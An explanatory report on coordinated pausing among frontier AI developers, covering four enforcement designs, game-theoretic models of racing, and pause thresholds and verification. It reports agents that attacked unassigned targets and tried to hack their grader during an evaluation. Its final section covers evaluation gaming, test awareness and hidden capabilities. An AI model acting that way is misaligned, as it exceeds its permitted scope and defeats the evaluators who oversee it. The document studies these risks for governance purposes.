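# Four ways to enforce a coordinated pause in AI development: public pressure, a developer agreement, a shared auditor and a legal mandate

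## What coordinated pausing is and the four ways to enforce it

Coordinated pausing is a proposed safety arrangement among the companies that build the most capable AI models. If one company finds that its model can do something sufficiently dangerous, it stops work on that model and the others stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the scheme and four ways to enforce it: public pressure, a contract among the developers, a single auditor working for all of them, and a law.

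Alaga and Schuett limit the scheme to frontier developers, companies whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached, because they assume that the most worrying capabilities will emerge only in frontier models. Some of these capabilities are unplanned. A developer trains a larger model on more data, hoping to improve its general performance, and the model can also find security holes in software, manipulate people or help design a biological weapon.

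Dangerous-capability evaluations test models for such abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these networks so far, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so customers using the public versions might be able to do much less. Anyone who wants to base a pause on such a test has to decide whether to count what a model can do with its safeguards off or only what it can do with them on.

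### Pausing, pacing and moratoriums

A pause is a temporary stop to specified work, such as training a model, releasing it or publishing the research behind it, until stated conditions hold. Pacing means slowing the rate at which models gain capabilities, without stopping. In 2026 most developers spoke of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to stop. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that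 the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September.

Coordinated pausing stops work only when a particular model fails a particular set of evaluations, and it stops only work related to that model. A general moratorium, by contrast, stops a whole class of work for everyone, regardless of test results. Examples of calls for a general moratorium include the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments and a later letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, against the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories to the later letter.

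This puts coordinated pausing somewhere between two positions debated in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China allows. Both are arguing about a halt to the whole field. A narrower, conditional pause is compatible with much of Amodei's essay, which says that safety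 depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. But endorsing pacing does not commit a company to pausing when its own model does badly on a test, let alone when a competitor's model does.

### The five steps

The scheme begins with tests of every frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The developer, an outside organisation or both together may write and run these tests. Alaga and Schuett want "sufficiently dangerous" to be interpreted narrowly because a pause is so intrusive, but they leave the exact threshold open.

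In the second step, the developer of a model that fails the tests pauses on its own. It stops training and fine-tuning that model and similar ones, and does not release them. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back publications that would help others build one. Restricting access works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall them, so participants in the scheme would have to refrain from open-sourcing frontier models. The two authors are less certain that a developer should stop doing the related research as well as publishing it.

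Stopping a dangerous model's training is harder to justify than withholding the model from customers, since a model that nobody outside the company can use may look harmless. Alaga and Schuett answer that more scaling would probably make a dangerous model more dangerous, and that even an unreleased model poses some risk, because staff use it internally and others may leak or steal it. An incident in the summer of 2026 strengthened their argument. Amodei recounts that during a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also bears out Alaga and Schuett's 2023 warning that the first step can itself do harm, because it involves trying to draw out dangerous behaviour.

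The third step makes the pause coordinated. Other developers learn of the failed evaluation and pause their own similar work, because similar models may well develop similar capabilities. They can hear of the failure directly from the developer whose model failed, through a public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor, an industry body or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett do not settle how similar two models must be before the pause extends from one to the other, but they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria.

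In the fourth step, during the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed, trains it to be safer, and prepares controls for any later release, such as limits on who may use it. An auditor who ran the evaluations could help diagnose the failure. Help from rival developers would be welcome in theory, but the two authors think confidentiality and antitrust law make it politically unrealistic. A third party should probably oversee the investigation.

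In the last step, developers resume work once the model reaches a safety threshold. This threshold could reasonably be stricter than the one that started the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Alaga and Schuett expect that, left to themselves, the other developers will want to restart before the one whose model failed, so it matters a great deal who gives permission. The sequence repeats each time a model fails.

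### Four designs and their ranking

All four designs keep these steps. They differ in who carries them out and in what happens to a developer that does not comply.

| Design | Who runs the evaluations | Who notifies other developers | Who checks compliance | Sanction | Who permits work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside organisations or both | Nobody in particular; results and incidents become public | Nobody; outsiders rely on whistleblowers | Public pressure and loss of reputation | Each developer for itself |
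| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers collectively |
| Shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | Damages for breach of the audit contract | The shared auditor |
| Legal mandate | An outside auditor, whom the developer must hire | The regulator | The regulator | Administrative fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

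Three of the four rows include an auditor, but its powers differ. Under a pausing agreement, the auditor only tests models, and the developers hold one another to the contract. A shared auditor (in the 2023 paper, a "mutual auditor") also tells every participating developer when to stop and when it may start again. Under a legal mandate, the auditor investigates and makes recommendations to a public authority, which makes the decision.

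Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last and accept it only as a stopgap while pressure builds for something better, because it has no enforcement. It is, however, the easiest design to bring about, since it is close to how developers already behaved in 2023. A pausing agreement would improve on it by making the promise to pause legally binding, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign one. They also note the antitrust concern and object to leaving public safety wholly in private hands. They consider the shared auditor "close to the sweet spot" between what is good for society and what has a realistic chance of happening. They think the arrangement should eventually become a legal mandate, because a regulator can secure the highest compliance and only this design gives a democratically legitimate body a part in the decision. But legislation takes time, and many experts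 feared that dangerous models might arrive very soon.

The ranking thus mixes two judgements, one about merit and one about political prospects. The second was always likely to age faster.

### The evidence in 2023

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that coordinated pausing was new, that there was no empirical evidence yet for its benefits, and that the case for them rested mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations". The benefit they stress most is that safety researchers could use the time to study a real model with a dangerous ability, where much earlier work had relied on theory or toy systems. They also argue that a developer that wants to avoid a pause has a reason to invest in safety and even to share its findings, so that competitors' models pass too.

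That last argument is weaker than it looks. A developer that fears a pause also has a reason to train its models just to pass the tests, a problem the paper discusses at some length. The paper also concedes that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Moreover, a pause might not slow progress for long. If developers kept improving their algorithms on small models during the pause, capabilities could jump when large training runs resumed, so the paper concludes that the restrictions must cover capabilities research as well as deployment.

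The closest thing to data in the paper is an opinion survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). A team that included Schuett sent 50 statements to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) One statement was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." Alaga and Schuett report that 93% agreed, but the survey's own table shows 47 of 51, or 92%. Of those 47, 38 agreed strongly. Two respondents disagreed.

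People who worked at the AI companies supported the idea less strongly, averaging 1.36 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.91 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 51 respondents, 49 agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate state actors and to other labs. But the statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model had the lowest average of all 50, and only 16 of the 38 people who answered it agreed. The third step of the scheme calls for something closer to an incident report, so the low score counts less against the scheme than it might seem to.

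The 92% figure supports few conclusions. The statement named no capability, threshold or length of time, and the survey team suspected that such abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. The sample was probably skewed towards experts the team already knew. Most readers would also have taken the statement to mean that a lab should pause because of its own model, and *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* lists the feasibility of coordinated pausing as an open question. The survey records what a small group of specialists thought in spring 2023 that AI companies ought to do, which doesn't show whether the companies would do it.

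### Two measures and an example

Credibility and participation are useful measures for comparing the designs. Credibility is how strongly others can expect a developer to pause when the trigger is met. Participation is how many of the developers able to build the dangerous model are covered by the arrangement. A developer that could build it but isn't covered is a non-participant. An arrangement can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Two companies bound by a contract with no loopholes have high credibility, but participation is poor if five others could build the same model. If all seven publish a blog post promising to pause, participation is complete, but credibility may be close to zero.

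An invented case helps to compare the designs. Developer A has trained a model but has not released it. The model fails a cyberattack evaluation by taking over a well-defended simulated company network without human help. Developer B is halfway through training a similar model and has not yet tested it. Developer C could also build a comparable model, but it has made no promise, signed no contract and hired no shared auditor. Under the scheme, both A and B are supposed to stop, although none of B's models has failed an evaluation.

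Something like the first half of this scenario happened in 2026, with the US government as coordinator. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then determined that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers. A finding about one developer's model can therefore delay another's. These measures restricted access and release, whereas the 2023 scheme would also have stopped training.

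In the invented case, credibility concerns A and B, while participation concerns C. Neither can make up for a complete failure of the other because, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge, even one developer that stays out might cause severe harm.

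## Why developers may keep going even when all would prefer to stop

Suppose Developer A's model has just failed its cyberattack evaluation, and Developers A and B must each decide whether to pause or continue. The payoffs below are illustrative and represent everything a developer cares about, including revenue, its position relative to competitors and its own exposure to the danger. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

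| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather pause together than continue together. But if A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by continuing, because it pulls ahead of B. If A expects B to continue, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both continue and get 1 each.

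Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and label the payoffs T for the temptation to continue alone (5), R for the reward of pausing together (3), P for the punishment of continuing together (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of pausing alone (0). Neither developer has to be reckless or misinformed for both to continue and end up in the bottom right cell. A promise to pause doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

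### Detection, penalties and fear

Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose the developers face the same choice every month, and δ is the weight each gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. Both begin by pausing. If one discovers that the other has broken the pause, it continues work from then on, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Pausing for good is worth R/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats, and whose rival finds out after k months, gets T for k months and P from then on, which is worth (T − δᵏ(T − P))/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good when

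δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so the pause holds if detection takes up to six months, but not seven. If the payoff from continuing alone is 9 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the pause holds only if detection takes no more than two months. If each developer could detect a breach within one month, the pause would hold even with a payoff of 21 from continuing alone.

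This argument works only if cheating can be punished later. If both developers knew the last month in which their restraint mattered, neither would have a reason to hold back in that month, and so neither would have a reason to hold back in the month before. Coordinated pausing partly avoids this problem because the sequence repeats whenever a model fails an evaluation, so a developer that cheats on one pause risks losing the other's cooperation in the next. But if a lead of a few months could settle the competition for good, there might be no later round. Another problem is that the punishment consists of resuming the work that the evaluation showed to be dangerous.

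A penalty doesn't depend on future rounds. If an outsider detects a breach with probability q and imposes a fine F, a developer that continues alone gets T − qF, and pausing is at least as good when qF is at least T − R, or 2. A 50% chance of detection therefore requires a fine of 4, and a 10% chance requires a fine of 20. An expected fine of 2 also gives a developer that doubts its rival a reason to pause, because if both continue, each expects 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by pausing alone. With an expected fine of only 1.5, continuing yields 3.5 against a rival that pauses and −0.5 against one that continues, so each developer wants to do the opposite of the other.

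Now suppose A and B each believe that a model like A's could cause a disaster that would harm them too, and that this belief cuts the payoff of continuing alone from 5 to 2.5. Pausing is then the best response if the rival pauses, but continuing is still best if the rival continues. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to A and continuing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), so A should pause if p is at least two thirds. At 60% confidence, A would continue (1.9 against 1.8), even though both developers would rather both pause and neither wants to cheat.

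The four designs change different quantities in this arithmetic. Under voluntary pausing, public anger can lower the payoff from continuing alone, and a public commitment can persuade B that A will stop. A pausing agreement adds the penalty. A shared auditor mainly improves detection, by shortening k and raising q. A legal mandate can change all of these and can also cover Developer C, which the table leaves out. If C continues whatever the others do, a joint pause by A and B may be worth much less than 3. If it is worth less than 1, A and B prefer to continue together and have no reason to set up penalties or detection.

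*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible AI development as a collective action problem of this kind. It names five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, which closely match the quantities above: trust that others will cooperate (p), a larger shared gain from cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), a smaller gain from exploiting others (T) and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates (P).

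### What developers know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses any safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

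If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the probability of disaster for n teams with enmity e is 1 − μ/(en) whenever μ is below en. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. At maximum enmity, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

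That seems to count against the transparency a pause depends on, but Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can learn only how close the race is. When firms can respond to each other, information also lets them reward restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

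What happens depends on the level of risk:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because advancing together raises their profits by more than the risk costs them.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is, because a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

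The middle range resembles the assurance game. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay during which a firm can hide its newest model from its rival. In the middle range, if the hazard has a low enough ceiling, the firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum delay. With a longer delay, a firm can sprint in secret and build a lead that makes up for its rival's later response. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access much like an employee's, could shorten the delay. At low risk, even immediate detection doesn't sustain pacing, so an evaluator inside each company helps only if the companies already face enough risk.

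Faster detection can even make firms less willing to stop early. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, that news of a stop arrives late, and that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is very small. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and quicker news of a rival's stop can at first make stopping early harder to sustain, because each firm would like to stop second and loses less by waiting when news arrives quickly. Detection has to become faster still before firms again do better by stopping without waiting. This favours a procedure that tells A and B to stop at the same moment over one that only tells B when A has stopped.

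### How far fear helps

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how probable doom must be for the race to become an assurance game. If one side builds superintelligence, it either keeps control and gets a payoff of W, or loses control and both sides get D, the payoff from doom. If both sides build it, each has an even chance of getting there first. If neither does, each gets 0. The race becomes an assurance game once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post argues that many of the people in charge should regard an agreement as feasible, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

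A modest fear of disaster makes a joint pause possible in principle but leaves it very fragile. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing, an 11% probability of doom puts the game just past the crossover. On the post's payoffs, each side would still have to be about 90% sure that the other would pause. At a 20% probability of doom, the required confidence falls to 44%.

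*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, each player compares deploying first with following a rival that has deployed first. A disaster hurts the follower too, so a larger potential loss makes both options worse without making waiting more attractive. Players may then race even though they expect to lose by it, and they do so under a wider range of conditions as the potential damage grows. The paper concludes that voluntary pause agreements probably won't work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar problem in an industry with many firms. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper also finds that commitment devices can help in some circumstances.

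The optimistic and pessimistic models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can keep the other side restrained. If a developer thinks its rival will go ahead regardless, greater fear of disaster gives it no more reason to pause. It expects to face the same disaster whether it pauses or not, and it would lose the lead by pausing.

The two sides may also face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between a pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. Companies aren't states, but the result suggests that B, which is only halfway through training, may be harder to hold to a pause than A.

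### More developers and longer pauses

Restraint by one developer achieves less when there are more than two. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise their joint payoff, extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

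Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario, and the 69 months depend on an assumed return to safety research, so these numbers are not forecasts. The more useful result is that auditing the labs' safety work without limiting their speed doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. A shared auditor that could only report on safety, and couldn't call a pause, would leave that incentive in place.

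Governments have long faced the same problem with treaties, since no higher authority can compel a country to join one or keep to it. Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties succeed when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to a pause between two countries. In Gan's model, the pause can hold as long as each country gains at least as much from pausing as it must spend to monitor the other closely enough to deter cheating.

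That condition gets harder to meet as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a country that resumes in secret can advance faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs in month 19. Halving those costs extends the agreement to month 32, while doubling them rules it out from the start. The dates depend on illustrative inputs, but the same mechanism would apply to companies that kept buying chips during a pause. In the repeated game, T would rise every month and the tolerable detection delay would shrink.

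### Which game developers are in

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, documents how much of the company's research and engineering its models already do. It warns that models may eventually build their successors without people, and argues that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. If developers could verify one another's restraint, it says, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

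According to Anthropic, a coordinated pause would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. One lab could pause at once, according to the essay, but that would mostly change who is in the lead.

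Taken at face value, the statement describes an assurance game, in which a developer pauses if it is confident that others will. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same thing. In both games, developers do better if all pause than if all continue, so they should welcome a verified joint pause. The games differ in whether a developer would secretly continue while others paused, and a promise conditional on verification doesn't settle that. The essay calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since a developer that kept going while others paused could inherit the lead, and such an incentive suggests a prisoner's dilemma.

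Other leaders' remarks are equally ambiguous. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He replied, "I think so." Amodei also favoured a slower pace but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These remarks show only that the executives prefer a joint pause to a joint race, although both Transformer and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describe them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

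The labs' behaviour also does little to show whether they face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says that no lab paused after the 2023 open letter because none could be confident the others would follow. That explanation fits an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would have carried on even with full confidence. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Jeremy Howard's complaint about Anthropic's essay, which is that the company still lets itself use its top-ranked model for frontier research. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, says a lab that wanted one would stop using its best model for that work and give everyone else access to it. But in both games a lab would continue while its rivals did, so the complaint doesn't show that Anthropic would break a joint pause.

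In one episode, fear outweighed competition for a while. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. No rival had to stop first. But OpenAI was responding to its own security failure, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would stop for a failed evaluation at another company.

A developer would give stronger evidence by accepting burdens before its rivals do, for example by giving outsiders enough access to catch it cheating or by agreeing to a penalty large enough to hurt. Without such evidence, designing for the prisoner's dilemma is safer. An expected penalty that makes pausing the best choice in that game also works in the assurance game, where reassurance alone might be enough. A scheme that relies on reassurance fails if even one developer would rather continue alone.

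## When a pause starts, what it covers and how it can be checked

A penalty deters a developer only if others can tell whether it broke the pause. Participants in any of the four designs therefore have to agree on the danger threshold, which is the evaluation result that starts a pause, and the safety threshold that ends it. They must also agree on which models and kinds of work the pause covers, and how to check that the work has stopped.

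### The danger threshold

Lowering the threshold for a pause catches more dangerous models but also stops work on more harmless ones. Suppose a needless pause causes a loss of C and a missed danger causes a loss of H. Pausing then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C/(C + H). If H is 19 times C, developers should pause once that probability exceeds 5%. But developers bear most of C, while much of H falls on the public, so a developer that sets its own threshold will probably demand more evidence of danger than the public would want.

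Coordination exposes each developer to more false alarms, because one developer's failed evaluation stops everyone. If the participants run 20 independent evaluations of harmless models in a year, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless joint pause is 64%. Requiring a second, independent evaluation to confirm each failure would cut that to about 5%. But if each evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models, the two together would catch only 81%.

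Developers' safety frameworks show how hard it is to put a threshold into words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to "double the rate of progress", meaning two years' normal progress in one. If effective computing power (more chips and better algorithms) normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth.

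OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model meets it if, given the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

These definitions describe abilities, so someone still has to decide which test results demonstrate them. Developer A's model took over one well-defended simulated network, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "many well-protected systems". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming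 "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't automatically start a pause either. Both companies respond with stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's 2026 policy instead makes its commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. Developers can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic changed one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds in May 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Such revisions may be improvements, but a joint scheme needs a threshold that no participant can change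 alone.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards of this kind. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is harsh, since the proposal is described as a starting point, but nobody could use it to tell Developer B to stop without a number or a test.

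### Which models and which work stop

Developer B's model has not failed any test, so B has to pause only if its model counts as similar to A's. Of the criteria that Alaga and Schuett suggest, computing power is the easiest to check, and it can be applied to a model still in training. But a limit based on computing power goes out of date quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's worked example of normal progress, a developer could match A's model a year later with a third of the computing power and stay below the limit. Architecture and training data might better explain why two models share an ability, but comparing them would require B to reveal trade secrets, and models with different designs can learn the same skills.

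Measured capability comes closest to what matters. US officials relied on it in 2026 when they judged GPT-5.6 similar to Anthropic's restricted models. But a half-trained model might fail at a cyberattack today and succeed in two months. A measure that tracks progress during training would help. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the actual next words in a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and a better model scores lower.

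To compare perplexity fairly, developers would have to use the same passages, keep them out of the training data and adjust for differences in how models divide up text. Even then, perplexity measures general ability, and two models with equal scores could differ greatly at hacking. The participants could use computing power or perplexity to decide which models to pause immediately, then let a developer resume if an outside evaluator finds no sign of the dangerous ability. B would be delayed by a few weeks if its model turned out to be harmless.

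A's staff might also keep using the unreleased model out of public view to write code and run experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. If a pause didn't cover internal use, staff could keep using a dangerous model to help build its successor.

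Anthropic and OpenAI already have separate rules for internal use of their models. Anthropic's published risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A pause could apply to any of these three stages.

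It is harder to separate the research a pause covers from the research it allows. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one can offset limits on another. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments with algorithms and data, training, and internal use of models to support either. They concede that many cases are borderline. In their example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% and devotes 51% to serving customers. Coordinated pausing would require an even finer distinction, since it stops only the research related to the model that failed.

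### The safety threshold

A failed test is evidence that a model is dangerous, so it makes sense to require more of the model at the end of a pause than at the start. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, that the evaluation misses one dangerous model in ten, and that harmless models always pass. A new model that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose another model fails, and after weeks of safety work its developer puts the chance that it is still dangerous at 50%. If it then passes the same evaluation, the chance is still about 9%. To get back to 0.5%, the developer would need an evaluation that misses only about one dangerous model in 190.

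The same evaluation would also be less informative the second time, because the developer will have spent the pause studying the failure and may have fixed what the test measures without fixing the underlying danger. Harder versions of the same test might not reveal that, which is why the tests should also be more varied.

A model might meet the safety threshold and still have the dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer would make "a strong argument" that people couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and the argument could rest on monitoring and security. This approach suits cyberattack skills, which a developer may be unable to remove without making the model worse at defending networks. But Anthropic concedes that people may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and Alaga and Schuett expect whoever makes the decision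 to need some discretion. If the threshold is too demanding, the pause could last a long time, and developers would have more reason to break it.

### How developers and models can get round the rules

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a pause is to train its model to pass the evaluations. Alaga and Schuett would keep the test questions and parts of the method secret, and would include long evaluations in which people intervene at several stages. These measures make it harder to prepare for a test, though a developer would still learn something about it from repeated attempts.

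Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. For every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model can register the difference without acting on it, and evidence on how much it affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which manipulating models' awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour by varying amounts and in different directions. In another experiment, adding or removing a model's explicit reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on its answers.

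In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue its findings on a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The paper also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. An evaluator would need access to the model's internals to do this. Much of this research concerns how models behave, but a danger threshold is most vulnerable to a model that hides what it can do.

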